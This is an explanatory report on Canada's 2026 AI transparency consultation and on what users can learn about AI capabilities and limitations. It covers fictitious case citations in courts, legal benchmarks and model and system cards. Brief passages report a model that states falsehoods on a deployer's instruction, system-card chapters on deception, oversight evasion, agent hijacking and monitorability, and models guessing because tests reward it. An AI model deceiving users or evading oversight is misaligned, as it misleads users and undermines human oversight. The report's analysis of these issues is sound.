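# Public information on what AI systems can and cannot do in Canada's 2026 transparency consultation

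## The consultation and what it asked about AI systems

Canada's public consultation on AI transparency covered what people, businesses and authorities should be able to find out about artificial intelligence. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for economic development, research and intellectual property, ran it from July 23 to September 23, 2026. One part concerned what an AI system can do, where it fails, what its maker built it for and what data went into it.

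ISED's discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, considers possible disclosure measures but proposes no specific obligation. It contains no draft law and no list of things that companies would have to publish. ISED wrote that the government's AI strategy commits it to work on transparency but "does not predetermine the outcomes". The consultation would help the government decide whether to act at all, and in what form. In *Ottawa wants the public's input on AI transparency rules*, published on launch day by the business news site The Logic, Hemmadi (2026) also reported that Ottawa was not yet suggesting any specific measures.

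### From the AI strategy to the consultation

Evan Solomon, Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, announced the consultation. ISED supports his office. Solomon, a former journalist, first won a seat in Parliament in April 2025. Two weeks later, Prime Minister Mark Carney created the AI ministry and gave it to him, according to North Shore News' *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025).

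In October 2025 the government held a broader consultation on what a new national AI strategy should contain. It drew more than 11,300 responses, and a task force of 28 experts also contributed reports. The government released the strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026. Its six pillars are protection of Canadians and their democracy, skills, business adoption, Canadian-controlled computing infrastructure, the growth of Canadian AI companies, and international partnerships.

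Transparency belongs to the protection pillar, but the reason for it is partly economic. At the July launch, Solomon said that "AI adoption moves at the speed of trust." ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* set a target of raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, and treated low trust as one of the main obstacles. It cited a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on AI training and literacy.

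The strategy's commitment on transparency was narrower than what ISED later asked about. The strategy promised work on transparency, "including capabilities like watermarking of AI-generated content", so that Canadians could better tell when they are dealing with an AI system or something it made. ("Capabilities" here means technical tools for marking content, not what an AI system can do.) That sentence does not mention information about what AI systems can and cannot do. The closest measure in the same part of the strategy is a planned Canada Trusted AI Certification program, meant to help people identify trustworthy products. Information about capabilities and limitations would help buyers judge a product themselves instead of relying on a certifier's verdict.

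By July the subject was a separate topic. In the news release announcing the consultation, Solomon said that Canadians need to know "what these systems can and cannot do" (Government of Canada, 2026). The subject still got less publicity than the question of how to tell people from machines. BNN Bloomberg's *Human or AI bot?* (2026), a Canadian Press story about Solomon's call for input, has a typical headline and mentions public access to information on capabilities and limitations only near the end.

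At the time of the consultation, the government already had a privacy bill and an online safety bill before Parliament. An earlier attempt at a general AI statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had lapsed in January 2025.

### How people could respond, and what has happened since

The government invited Canadians and residents of Canada, businesses, researchers, civil society organizations, and First Nations, Inuit and Métis groups to fill in an anonymous online survey or email comments. Anyone could take part, so the answers will show what interested people and organizations think, which may differ from what a representative sample of Canadians would think.

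On its official consultation web page, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), ISED warned that submissions would be public documents and that it might post them online. It told respondents to leave out anything personal or confidential. This rule is sensible, but it makes the question about how to protect confidential business information a little harder to answer. A company could argue in general terms that certain technical details must stay secret, but it could not include those details to support the argument.

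ISED promised to review the submissions and publish a "What We Heard" report, the Canadian government's usual name for a summary of responses. By early December 2026, no report, draft measure or other official follow-up had appeared. Solomon spoke about AI safeguards at a press conference in Vancouver on November 10, citing the pending legislation, a planned digital regulator and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies AI risks. Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, reported no comment from him on the outcome of the transparency consultation. The material published so far comes from respondents. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) published his submission in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* on September 23, and the digital rights group OpenMedia (2026) posted its own on October 5.

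Ten weeks without a report is not unusual for ISED. The government published its summary of the October 2025 strategy consultation on February 2, 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026), about three months after that consultation. ISED's earlier consultation on copyright and generative AI closed on January 15, 2024, and the department released its "What We Heard" report almost 13 months later, on February 11, 2025, according to *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies* (Khan, 2025). If those two cases are any guide, the transparency report could come between late December 2026 and the autumn of 2027.

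ISED said that it might use AI tools to process the feedback if the volume called for it, as it has done before. For the strategy consultation, it used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to read 64,600 answers to 26 questions and identify common themes. Geist (2026) criticized the resulting report in *An Illusion of Consensus* and pointed out how heavily its analysis relied on AI. In the present consultation, models looking for common themes may well miss a detailed proposal that only one or two respondents made, and the useful answers on a technical matter such as the content of AI documentation could be of that kind.

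### The five areas

ISED divided the subject into five areas and gave each its own chapter of background and questions.

- "AI-Generated Content" is about how people can detect and identify text, images, audio and video that an AI system produced.
- "AI Interaction" is about letting people know when they are dealing with an AI system, for example a customer service chatbot that goes by a human name.
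- "Information about AI Systems" is about making consistent and understandable information available on how systems are developed, what they can do and where they fall short.
- "AI Incidents" is about tracking serious cases in which AI systems fail, behave unexpectedly or fall to an attacker.
- "AI Agents" is about following the activity of systems that take actions for a user, such as shopping or sending email, and their dealings with one another.

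The areas overlap. In the chapter on AI interaction, for example, ISED said that telling people they are talking to a machine may not be enough if they do not know what the machine is for. It left the wider question of capabilities and limitations to "Information about AI Systems".

### Who is who, and what counts as transparency

ISED used three terms for the parties involved. Developers build AI models and systems. Deployers are organizations that integrate AI into the products, services and processes they offer or operate. Users are the individuals and organizations that ultimately use the systems.

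ISED noted that one company can hold several of these roles at once. For example, a firm might sell a legal research tool that runs on a model from a large AI company. The AI company is a developer. The firm is a deployer because it has put someone else's AI into its product, but it is arguably also a developer because it has built an AI system. A lawyer who searches for cases with the tool is a user. If the lawyer's practice builds the tool into a service for clients, the practice starts to look like a deployer. Each party may also know little about what the others did, including which safeguards they applied. ISED concluded that responsibilities "do not map neatly onto a single actor".

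In its widest sense, ISED wrote, transparency refers to "the availability of information about AI systems", such as when someone is using them, how they work, and what their capabilities and limitations are. The information can be a disclosure, a notice, an explanation or a report. A developer or deployer may provide it to another company, a user, or a government body such as a regulator.

Under this definition, what transparency means in practice depends on who needs the information. A customer in a chat window may only need to know that they are talking to a machine. A worker whose employer rates performance with an algorithm may need to know which factors count and how to contest the result. A company buying an AI product may want technical documentation on how the developer built it and how to use it. Regulators may need to learn which firm made which design decision, and researchers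 may want aggregate figures on where organizations use AI and what harm results. ISED called these needs related but distinct. "More transparency" is therefore too vague to be a policy on its own, since a measure that helps the buyer of an AI product may do nothing for the worker.

ISED also cautioned, "Transparency will not address all risks from AI." It said transparency can still support informed decisions, accountability and good business practice, and help show where the government needs to intervene further. The caveat is quite relevant to information about a system's limitations, because a notice that a system sometimes invents facts does not make the system more reliable. Any benefit depends on what people do after reading the notice, or on what a regulator does with the same information.

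### The questions on "Information about AI Systems"

ISED sorted the information in this area into two kinds. The first covers a system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The second covers how the developer made the system, including its training data. ISED wrote that both kinds affect whether people can rely on a system appropriately. It then asked the public four groups of questions.

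The consultation first asked users what they would like to know to make informed choices about when and how to use AI. It also asked for which AI products, and when, this information matters most to them. ISED addressed these questions to "you", and a person with no technical background could answer them. The answers will provide a useful record of what people say they want, but people do not always read or use the information they ask for.

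In its questions about business, ISED asked what information companies need to adopt AI safely and responsibly, and whether they have it now. It then asked how the government can best balance greater transparency against protecting confidential business information, and it expressly included "input transparency", meaning disclosure of the data used to train a model. Input transparency is an odd fit for the business questions. A few paragraphs earlier, ISED had explained that individuals may want to know whether a developer used their personal information, and that writers, artists and other rightsholders want to know whether developers used their works. These people are not businesses deciding whether to adopt AI, and the area has no separate question for them, though they could still raise the matter under the more general questions or by email.

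ISED asked who in the chain of developers, deployers and others is "best placed" to provide which information about AI systems, how they are created, and their capabilities and limitations. In the chapters on AI-generated content, AI interaction and AI agents, it asked who "should be responsible". The difference may be an accident of drafting, but the two questions can have different answers. The party that knows most about a model's weaknesses could be a foreign developer with no direct relationship to the Canadian customer, and a government might prefer to place the duty on the company that deals with that customer directly.

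Finally, ISED asked whether existing disclosure practices and legal frameworks are sufficient and, if not, where the gaps are and what the government should do. It listed possible instruments ranging from regulation to literacy programs. Respondents could answer that no government action is needed, but ISED had already provisionally identified a problem and was asking mainly how to address it. It described current industry practice as inconsistent, with no common standard for what companies disclose, to whom and in what format, and said it was an open question whether existing documents give people the information they need.

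ISED also gave less detail about remedies on this topic than on others. For AI agents, it named some possible disclosures, such as the types of action an agent can take and how humans oversee it. For incidents, it described both mandatory reporting and voluntary schemes that would not assign fault. For information about AI systems, it said only that the government was considering "a range of possible approaches" to transparency about capabilities, limitations and governance practices (how companies manage the risks of their own systems). The closest it came to a concrete option was to mention that some observers favour standard templates for AI documentation, while others think rigid formats would not suit such different systems.

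The paper ends with a few questions that apply to all five areas. ISED asked when transparency matters most and whether action in any area would be premature. It also asked how measures should account for small and medium-sized firms, how federal measures could fit with provincial, territorial and foreign ones, and how to design measures that keep up with the technology.

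## What it means to know an AI system's capabilities and limitations

Splitting ISED's two kinds of information about AI systems into four helps a person decide whether to rely on an answer. The examples in the last column describe an imaginary legal research tool.

| Kind of information | What it covers | The user's question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | The purposes and settings for which a developer or deployer says the system is suited | Is this product meant for my task? | For lawyers researching Ontario civil cases |
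| Capabilities | What the system does reliably | How well does it do my task? | Finds the leading appeal decision in nine searches out of ten |
| Limitations | The tasks and conditions in which its output becomes unreliable | When should I check the answer, or not use the tool? | Misses most tribunal rulings and anything from the past month |
| How the system was made | Its design, training data and testing | Why does it behave this way, and whose material went into it? | Another company's language model, plus search over a database of court decisions |

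Statements about an AI system's capabilities and limitations are claims about its performance, which outsiders can check if they have access to the system. A company can declare a system's intended use without testing it, and the system's performance may not match that declaration. A general chatbot may draft a decent legal argument although nobody marketed it for legal work, and a product sold for legal research may be bad at it. A disclaimer such as "Not for legal advice" mostly concerns who is to blame for errors, and gives users little information about how accurate the answers are.

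Information about how an AI system was made is indirect evidence of what it can and cannot do. Few users could predict a system's answers from a description of its training data, though an auditor or a copyright holder may need that description for other reasons.

### Where the errors come from

One limitation the discussion paper mentions is the training cut-off. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns from text that ends at some date. Unless the product supplies newer information, the model answers questions about later events from that older text. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) rechecked a set of questions they had written from Thai statutes as of 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations no longer matched the law, including the one for the minimum age of marriage. This gives a rough idea of how fast legal knowledge goes out of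 date. The share is small, but an outdated answer contains no sign that it is outdated.

ISED also warned that users may not recognize when a response comes from probabilities in the training data rather than from a verified source. A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and the software picks one. This procedure does not look up facts. It produces both true and false statements, and they can sound equally confident.

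National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) uses a guessing game to show how a chatbot can invent a citation. Someone who has to name the leading Ontario case on spousal support, without knowing it, might offer "Smith v. Smith, 2018 ONSC 1234". The guess is plausible because Smith is a common surname, ONSC is the code for the busy Ontario Superior Court, and the format is right. A chatbot without access to a legal database can assemble a citation in much the same way. Such an invention is usually called a hallucination. The Canadian Association of Law Libraries' *AI in Legal Research and Writing Applications*, a guide for people who buy and use legal AI tools, defines the term more broadly to include a false claim that a real source supports a statement.

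Training can make the guessing worse. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) summarizes an argument that models keep guessing because the usual tests reward it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. In legal work, however, a wrong answer can be worse than none. If a wrong citation does five times as much harm as an unnecessary trip to the library, a model should answer only when its chance of error is below one in five, though nobody seems to have measured the true ratio.

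The last limitation is failure outside the intended setting. A model tends to do best on material that resembles its training data. In the test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, only five of the open-weight models (models that anyone can download) could recall any Thai law without a search tool. For general chatbots, however, the limits of the intended setting are hard to define. ISED's examples of broad consumer use include help with search, so a person who asks a chatbot to find a court decision is arguably using it as intended.

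### What retrieval and curated data change

Many products now use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents, puts the passages it finds into the model's input, and instructs the model to answer from them. This reduces the cut-off problem, because the company can update the collection without retraining the model, and it gives the user a source to open. Curation limits the search to chosen material, such as published court decisions but not blog posts. The model still writes the answer by the same probabilistic process, so it can misread a passage or add something the passage doesn't contain.

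Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models on 500 questions taken from real Thai court decisions. Each model answered from memory, then with the relevant law provided, and then with a search tool. With search, 27 models did better than from memory and six did worse. The best one scored 7.78 out of 10 on the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination. Search usually helps, but it does not make a model's legal answers dependable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that even systems with web search fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

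Current sources can also be the wrong ones. In a Thai Supreme Court case from 2014, a woman claimed her late sister's lump sum from the social security fund. The law in force did not list siblings among the heirs, but a 2015 amendment added some. When researchers gave a model today's text, the model's answer was that she could inherit, which was wrong for her case. Across 13 open-weight models, reading the current version of an amended section lowered scores by a quarter of a point out of 10, and not having a repealed section lowered them by 0.79. Describing a product as offering "up-to-date law" would therefore not be enough for someone whose dispute began three years ago, who would also need to know whether the tool can find old versions.

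### How reliable models were in 2026

Some widely quoted error rates are now too old to describe current products. In a 2024 study, general models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries, with GPT-4 having the lowest rate. In research published in 2025, commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight models on 92 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 case citations. Each model had been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. About 25% of the citations from the earlier GPT-3.5 models were fictitious or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

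The newest of these models dates from late 2025, and all eight were the defaults offered for free, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Still, a public notice based on the GPT-3.5 rate would already have misdescribed the later models.

Models also have trouble telling whether a real source supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that frontier models, the most advanced ones available, accepted 40–63% of citations that were on the right topic but supported a different point. Demir adapted a test in which a model reads an excerpt from an American court opinion and picks the holding (the legal conclusion) for which the court cited an earlier case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. The six text-generating models still chose a holding in 37.8%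 to 85.6% of those questions. All six were relatively cheap models on low reasoning settings, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024, so flagship models could do better.

Given these results, a useful warning would tell people to check whether a cited case supports the argument, not only whether it exists. The best models now seldom cite cases that don't exist, but checking for them still matters for people using weaker or free models, who may include many of those without a lawyer.

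### One model in two products

Suppose two products run on the same language model. One is a general chatbot with web search turned off, and the other is a legal research tool. A condominium owner in British Columbia asks each which cases require the owners' corporation to pay for a repair.

In the chatbot, the model receives the question and some general instructions. It writes an answer from patterns in its training data, and any case it names may be real, garbled or invented. In the legal tool, software searches a database of decisions, ranks the results and passes the best passages to the model with an instruction to cite only those. The software might then check that each cited case is in the database before showing the owner an answer with links.

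The legal tool will probably produce fewer made-up cases, but it can fail in another way. If its database leaves out the tribunal that decides many of these disputes, the search may return only a loosely related court ruling. Depending on how the vendor set it up, the tool might then report that it found nothing suitable, or it might present the ruling as more relevant than it is. If the owner goes back to the chatbot and turns on web search, that product changes too, even though the model is the same.

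A description of the model would be the same in all these situations. It could include the cut-off date and some test scores, but it would leave out the database, the ranking, the instructions and the citation check. In its guide, the Canadian Association of Law Libraries asks vendors for many such details as well as the name of the underlying model. It asks which courts and years the data covers, when the vendor last updated it, and where the gaps are. It also asks how the tool responds when it cannot produce an answer, what percentage of its output is hallucinatory, and whether that percentage varies by task.

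Experiments confirm that the surrounding software matters. Demir halved the number of wrong citations from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, without changing the model, by accepting an answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed. Such a check also sends more questions to a person for review, which a buyer would want to know. It can be hard to predict from the model alone whether added software will help or hurt, as with the six models that did worse with a search tool.

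ISED recognized that similar models can produce very different products. Documents about models, such as the model cards many developers publish, therefore cannot cover all of a user's questions, even when those documents are complete.

### The fictitious cases in Canadian courts

ISED's case study for this area is about invented case law. A review of decisions from January 2024 to March 2026 on CanLII, a free database of Canadian law, identified 132 decisions, from 44 courts and tribunals, in which at least one party had cited a fictitious case as legal authority. In 96 of them (73%), the court or tribunal found or inferred that AI had generated the fictitious cases.

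The review very probably came from Courtready, a Toronto company that makes tools for people going to court and keeps a running database of such decisions. In its March announcement, Courtready (2026) counted 111 decisions from 42 bodies by March 10, with AI found or presumed in 82. National Magazine reported that the count had reached 138 decisions from 45 bodies by April 13, including 102 with AI. ISED's three figures all fall between the March and April counts.

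Courtready searched CanLII by hand, using keywords meant to match the language judges use when they discuss AI or cannot verify a citation. This method misses unpublished decisions, unusual wording and fake cases that nobody noticed, so the true number must be higher. Anyone can look up the decisions, so the count doesn't depend on trusting Courtready, which had a commercial reason to publicize the problem because it launched a citation-checking tool in the same announcement.

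The 36 decisions without a finding about AI are not evidence that people invented those cases themselves. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Inconsistent consequences*, points out that such a finding takes time, and a busy tribunal can often just ignore the fake citation and decide the case on other grounds. (Tom Macintosh Zheng is a co-founder of Courtready.)

The count rose from seven decisions in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with another 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026. This does not show that models got worse, because more people may have used chatbots for legal work and judges may have become better at spotting fakes. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document. The number of fakes can therefore grow even if the share of fakes falls.

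*Beyond Fake Cases*, Macintosh Zheng's column in Slaw, describes 28 further Canadian decisions about misuse of AI other than citing fictitious cases. At one Ontario hearing, the judge called a recess so that a party could look for a passage it had quoted from a real, correctly cited decision, but AI had invented the quotation. In another matter, a party quoted paragraph 150 of a decision that has 124 paragraphs.

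### Which disclosure would have helped

ISED cited the 132 decisions as an example of what happens when people use AI systems outside their intended context or do not understand their limits. Lack of understanding is a plausible explanation for many of them. In 82% of the decisions counted by mid-April, the party who cited the fake case had no lawyer, and American courts have observed that people without lawyers often do not know that AI can fabricate cases. But the published totals do not show what each party knew or which product they used.

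The chatbots carried warnings. National Magazine quotes the typical one, "AI can make mistakes", and compares it to fine print. The warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check more carefully. It also doesn't tell them that a chatbot can invent court cases.

A more promising disclosure would appear next to the citation. It would state that the product has not looked the case up in any legal database, and link to CanLII, where the user can search for it in a minute. This would apply ISED's distinction between generated and retrieved answers when the user sees the citation. Only the company that runs the product can provide this disclosure, because the model's developer may not know whether a search took place. Experiments on warnings give some evidence about whether people would act on it. The disclosure would do little about false quotations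 or real cases that do not support the argument, unless the user also read the decision.

Published error rates would have helped a law library choose between two tools, but someone preparing for a hearing alone is unlikely to look for them. Courts could also warn people directly through their own rules and forms. However, Macintosh Zheng (2026) reports in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* that 167 of the 249 had no AI policy in July 2026.

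In some cases no disclosure would have been enough. On August 11, 2026, the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered a man to pay his ex-wife $1,000 after he cited four nonexistent decisions from ChatGPT in a dispute over the division of their assets. The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026) reports that a lawyer had told him the cases did not exist, which was better information than any label could have given him, but he filed his arguments without removing them. Similarly, for lawyers who know the risk but skip the check for lack of time, a product that leaves out citations it cannot find would do more than a notice.

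### Why no list of capabilities is final

Even an honest and careful developer cannot write a final account of what a general-purpose model can do, because the results depend partly on how people ask. When Demir added a "none of these" option to the original test and removed some of the correct holdings, the accuracy of all ten models in the study fell by 9.9 to 18.7 percentage points. A lawyer relying on the original scores would have overestimated the models' accuracy in real research, where the right case is often not among the candidates.

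Ordinary users also phrase things differently from the people who write tests. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without legal training may describe their problem in lay terms or start from a mistaken idea of the law, and that a model may build on the mistake. This concern is plausible but largely unmeasured. It suggests that a score on well-formed legal questions could overstate how well a model serves someone without a lawyer.

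Updates also make it difficult to know what a system can do. The free version of ChatGPT went through eight default models in about two years under the same product name, and its rate of fictitious citations fell and then rose again. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found similarly inconsistent changes in academic references. The share of invented references fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between two generations of small OpenAI models, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two generations of Anthropic's small Haiku model. All four models are now out of date, but it is probably still true that a newer version can be worse at a particular task.

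The main difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks. A spam filter has one task, and two numbers describe its performance fairly well: how much spam it lets through and how much real mail it blocks. A chatbot may have to draft a will and explain a blood test, and its error rate can be different for each. The Thai researchers needed 1,670 questions in 17 areas of law to examine one profession in one country. No developer can test everything that users will try, so a document may omit a task only because nobody tested it.

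A statement about capabilities is most useful when it includes the conditions of the test. A buyer learns almost nothing from the claim that a tool is "good at legal research." A more useful statement would be that a named version of the tool, with search turned on, found the right Ontario appeal decision in 90 of 100 test questions in October 2026. The buyer could then ask for a new test after the next update.

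## Model cards and system cards, and who checks them

People who want to know an AI system's test conditions and known failures usually have to consult a document its developer wrote. ISED distinguishes two kinds. A model card typically describes a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, so that people can judge whether it suits their task. A system card describes how a deployed system behaves in practice, including its safeguards. Many leading developers publish these documents voluntarily, and some foreign laws now require related ones. Companies use the names loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic publish "system cards" for their most advanced models, while Google and xAI publish "model cards" for similar ones.

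### From two pages to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google and one was at the University of Toronto. The paper responded to a series of failures that became known only after companies had put their models into use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have learned this from the documentation, which rarely included results for separate groups of people.

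Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections:

- Model details: who built the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the main uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that might change how well the model works.
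- Metrics: how the developer measured performance, and why in that way.
- Evaluation data: what the developer tested the model on.
- Training data: the same details for the data the model learned from, where possible.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each group separately and for combinations, such as older women.
- Ethical considerations.
- Caveats and recommendations.

Warning labels on food and toys inspired the entry for out-of-scope uses. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). That warning is specific enough to follow, unlike "AI can make mistakes".

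The original proposal gave developers some leeway. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data, and in that case asked for minimal details, such as how the data is distributed across the relevant groups. They also wrote that developers could tailor the sections to the model and its audience, and that the format was not meant to require them to reveal proprietary techniques.

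The original model card proposal included two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model has a single task, so a page or two can cover it fairly well. Google later published a card for its face detection service that used pictures to explain the limits, such as a blurred photograph of a woman to show that the model might miss blurry faces. *5 things to know about AI model cards*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, about five years after the original proposal, describes that card and several others. It concludes that model cards were in practice written for developers and researchers, even though they were also meant for curious members of the public.

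Model cards spread widely among people who share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,000 of them from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. It found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which gave developers who wanted users some reason to write one.

The documents that accompany the most advanced models have since become longer and now cover different subjects. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, has a chapter of about one page on hallucinations and a 28-page chapter on monitorability, meaning how well people or software can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning.

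Most of this growth is probably a response to what the models can now do. A model card for a smile detector did not need to cover whether it could help build a weapon or hide its intentions. But the added pages mostly concern severe risks to society, and they are more useful to safety researchers and regulators than to someone choosing a chatbot. Some of the text also protects the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards, wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that a lot of the content has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as one would expect, and that he tries to skip it.

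### One system card, read as a user would read it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a fair example of current practice. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 blocks fewer of them, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organizations it has vetted.

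The document is more than 200 pages long. After a four-page summary and the table of contents, the chapters divide up as follows.

| Chapter | Starts on page | Length in pages | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | 11 | 3 | Training data, usage policy, who ran the tests |
| RSP evaluations | 14 | 31 | Weapons, automated AI research and other catastrophic risks |
| Cyber | 45 | 14 | Ability to find and exploit security flaws |
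| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59 | 18 | Responses to harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
| Agentic safety | 77 | 13 | Misuse and hijacking of the model when it acts for a user |
| Alignment assessment | 90 | 49 | Deception, evasion of oversight, honesty |
| Model welfare assessment | 139 | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 166 | 40 | Test scores for coding, science, office work, health and languages |

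Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use, and its card has little information on what the model is for. The card has no chapter on intended uses, and no real counterpart to the field that Mitchell and colleagues placed second in their format, which covers intended and out-of-scope uses. The introduction refers readers to a separate usage policy for prohibited uses and the conditions on high-risk ones. Perhaps Anthropic had little choice, since a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks.

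The model's strengths are easy to find in the summary, where Anthropic names coding, knowledge work and problem-solving, and reports that the new models beat their predecessors on most tests. The biggest gains were in scientific and engineering work done through a command line, in operating a computer, and in long professional tasks. Nearly all of these statements compare the new models with earlier ones. That helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but someone new to AI also needs to know how often the model gets a particular kind of task right.

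Anthropic is more open about failures than one might expect from a company describing its own product. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than the previous Mythos, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. This matters to anyone who asks it for a court case with web search turned off. Mythos 5.1 is also "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. If a company that builds a product on the model instructs it to state something false, it complies more often when it judges the harm to be low, which that company's customers might want to know. Anthropic also warns that Fable 5.1's safeguards block some harmless requests and that the quality of answers varies by language.

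This information is hard to find. The remarks on factual questions and honesty are on page 4, in a paragraph about "alignment" that opens with a security incident during outside testing. The detailed results on factual hallucinations take up about one page, starting on page 122. The results for languages other than English begin on page 199, where a French-speaking user would have to look for figures behind the remark about language. The only law test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, is on page 192. No heading in the table of contents refers to invented citations, the problem ISED chose for its case study.

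The description of the training data takes up less than a page. Anthropic combined material from the open internet with datasets, some public and some private, and with synthetic data that other models produced. Its web crawler follows the instructions that website owners post for crawlers and does not enter pages that require a password. The model's knowledge ends in June 2026, which is the most useful of these facts for an ordinary user and is easy to understand. The description names no datasets and gives no proportions, so a novelist cannot learn from it whether Anthropic used a particular book. IAPP had pointed out the same weakness in much earlier cards. "Publicly available" can include private information that became public through a leak, which people outside the industry may not realize.

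Other omissions concern how Anthropic built the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed as undisclosed the June versions of Fable and Mythos's number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up a model), architecture, training data and methods. Few ordinary users would need the first two. A more important gap for them is that the card mainly describes a model, while they use a product. Anthropic did test the model with the standing instructions it uses on its own website, and found that they improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Another company's product, with different instructions and a different database, would need its own document.

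At a generous estimate, a patient reader without technical training could follow seven of the document's roughly 200 pages, and would still need to skip some passages. The introduction is mostly plain, as are parts of the summary. But the summary also refers to "the helpful-only variant" and a "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold", which make sense only to readers who know Anthropic's safety policy. The remaining chapters are written for readers who already know dozens of named tests.

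OpenAI has tried to address the card's length by publishing a shorter text alongside it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists "the most important things to know" about the safety of the launch, starting with the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. This matters a great deal to the public, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to trust an answer. A short summary for users would have to include different facts.

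Anyone who reads a card has to keep up with corrections and new versions. Two days after releasing its June card, Anthropic (*System Card*, 2026) corrected several charts that had named the wrong one of the two models, and also corrected which setting gave Fable 5 its best result on one test. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, adding that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Both companies listed the changes openly, as good practice requires, but a reader relying on a downloaded copy of the original would have missed them.

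When a new version of a model comes out, a whole new document replaces the old one. On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a model from a different line, with its own *System Card* (2026). On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the models in the example, ten weeks after the card for those earlier models came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. A law library following just these two companies would have had five long documents to read between early September and late November.

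### How researchers have graded the documents

One system card can't show how the whole industry behaves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other American universities, has compared how much companies disclose since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), lists 100 pieces of information that a developer could disclose: 34 about the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about its distribution and use. A company's score is the number of items on which it disclosed enough.

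Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM received 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney received 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers. This fits ISED's remark that business customers increasingly ask for documentation, and it suggests that consumers, who rarely negotiate with a developer, have less influence on what companies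 publish.

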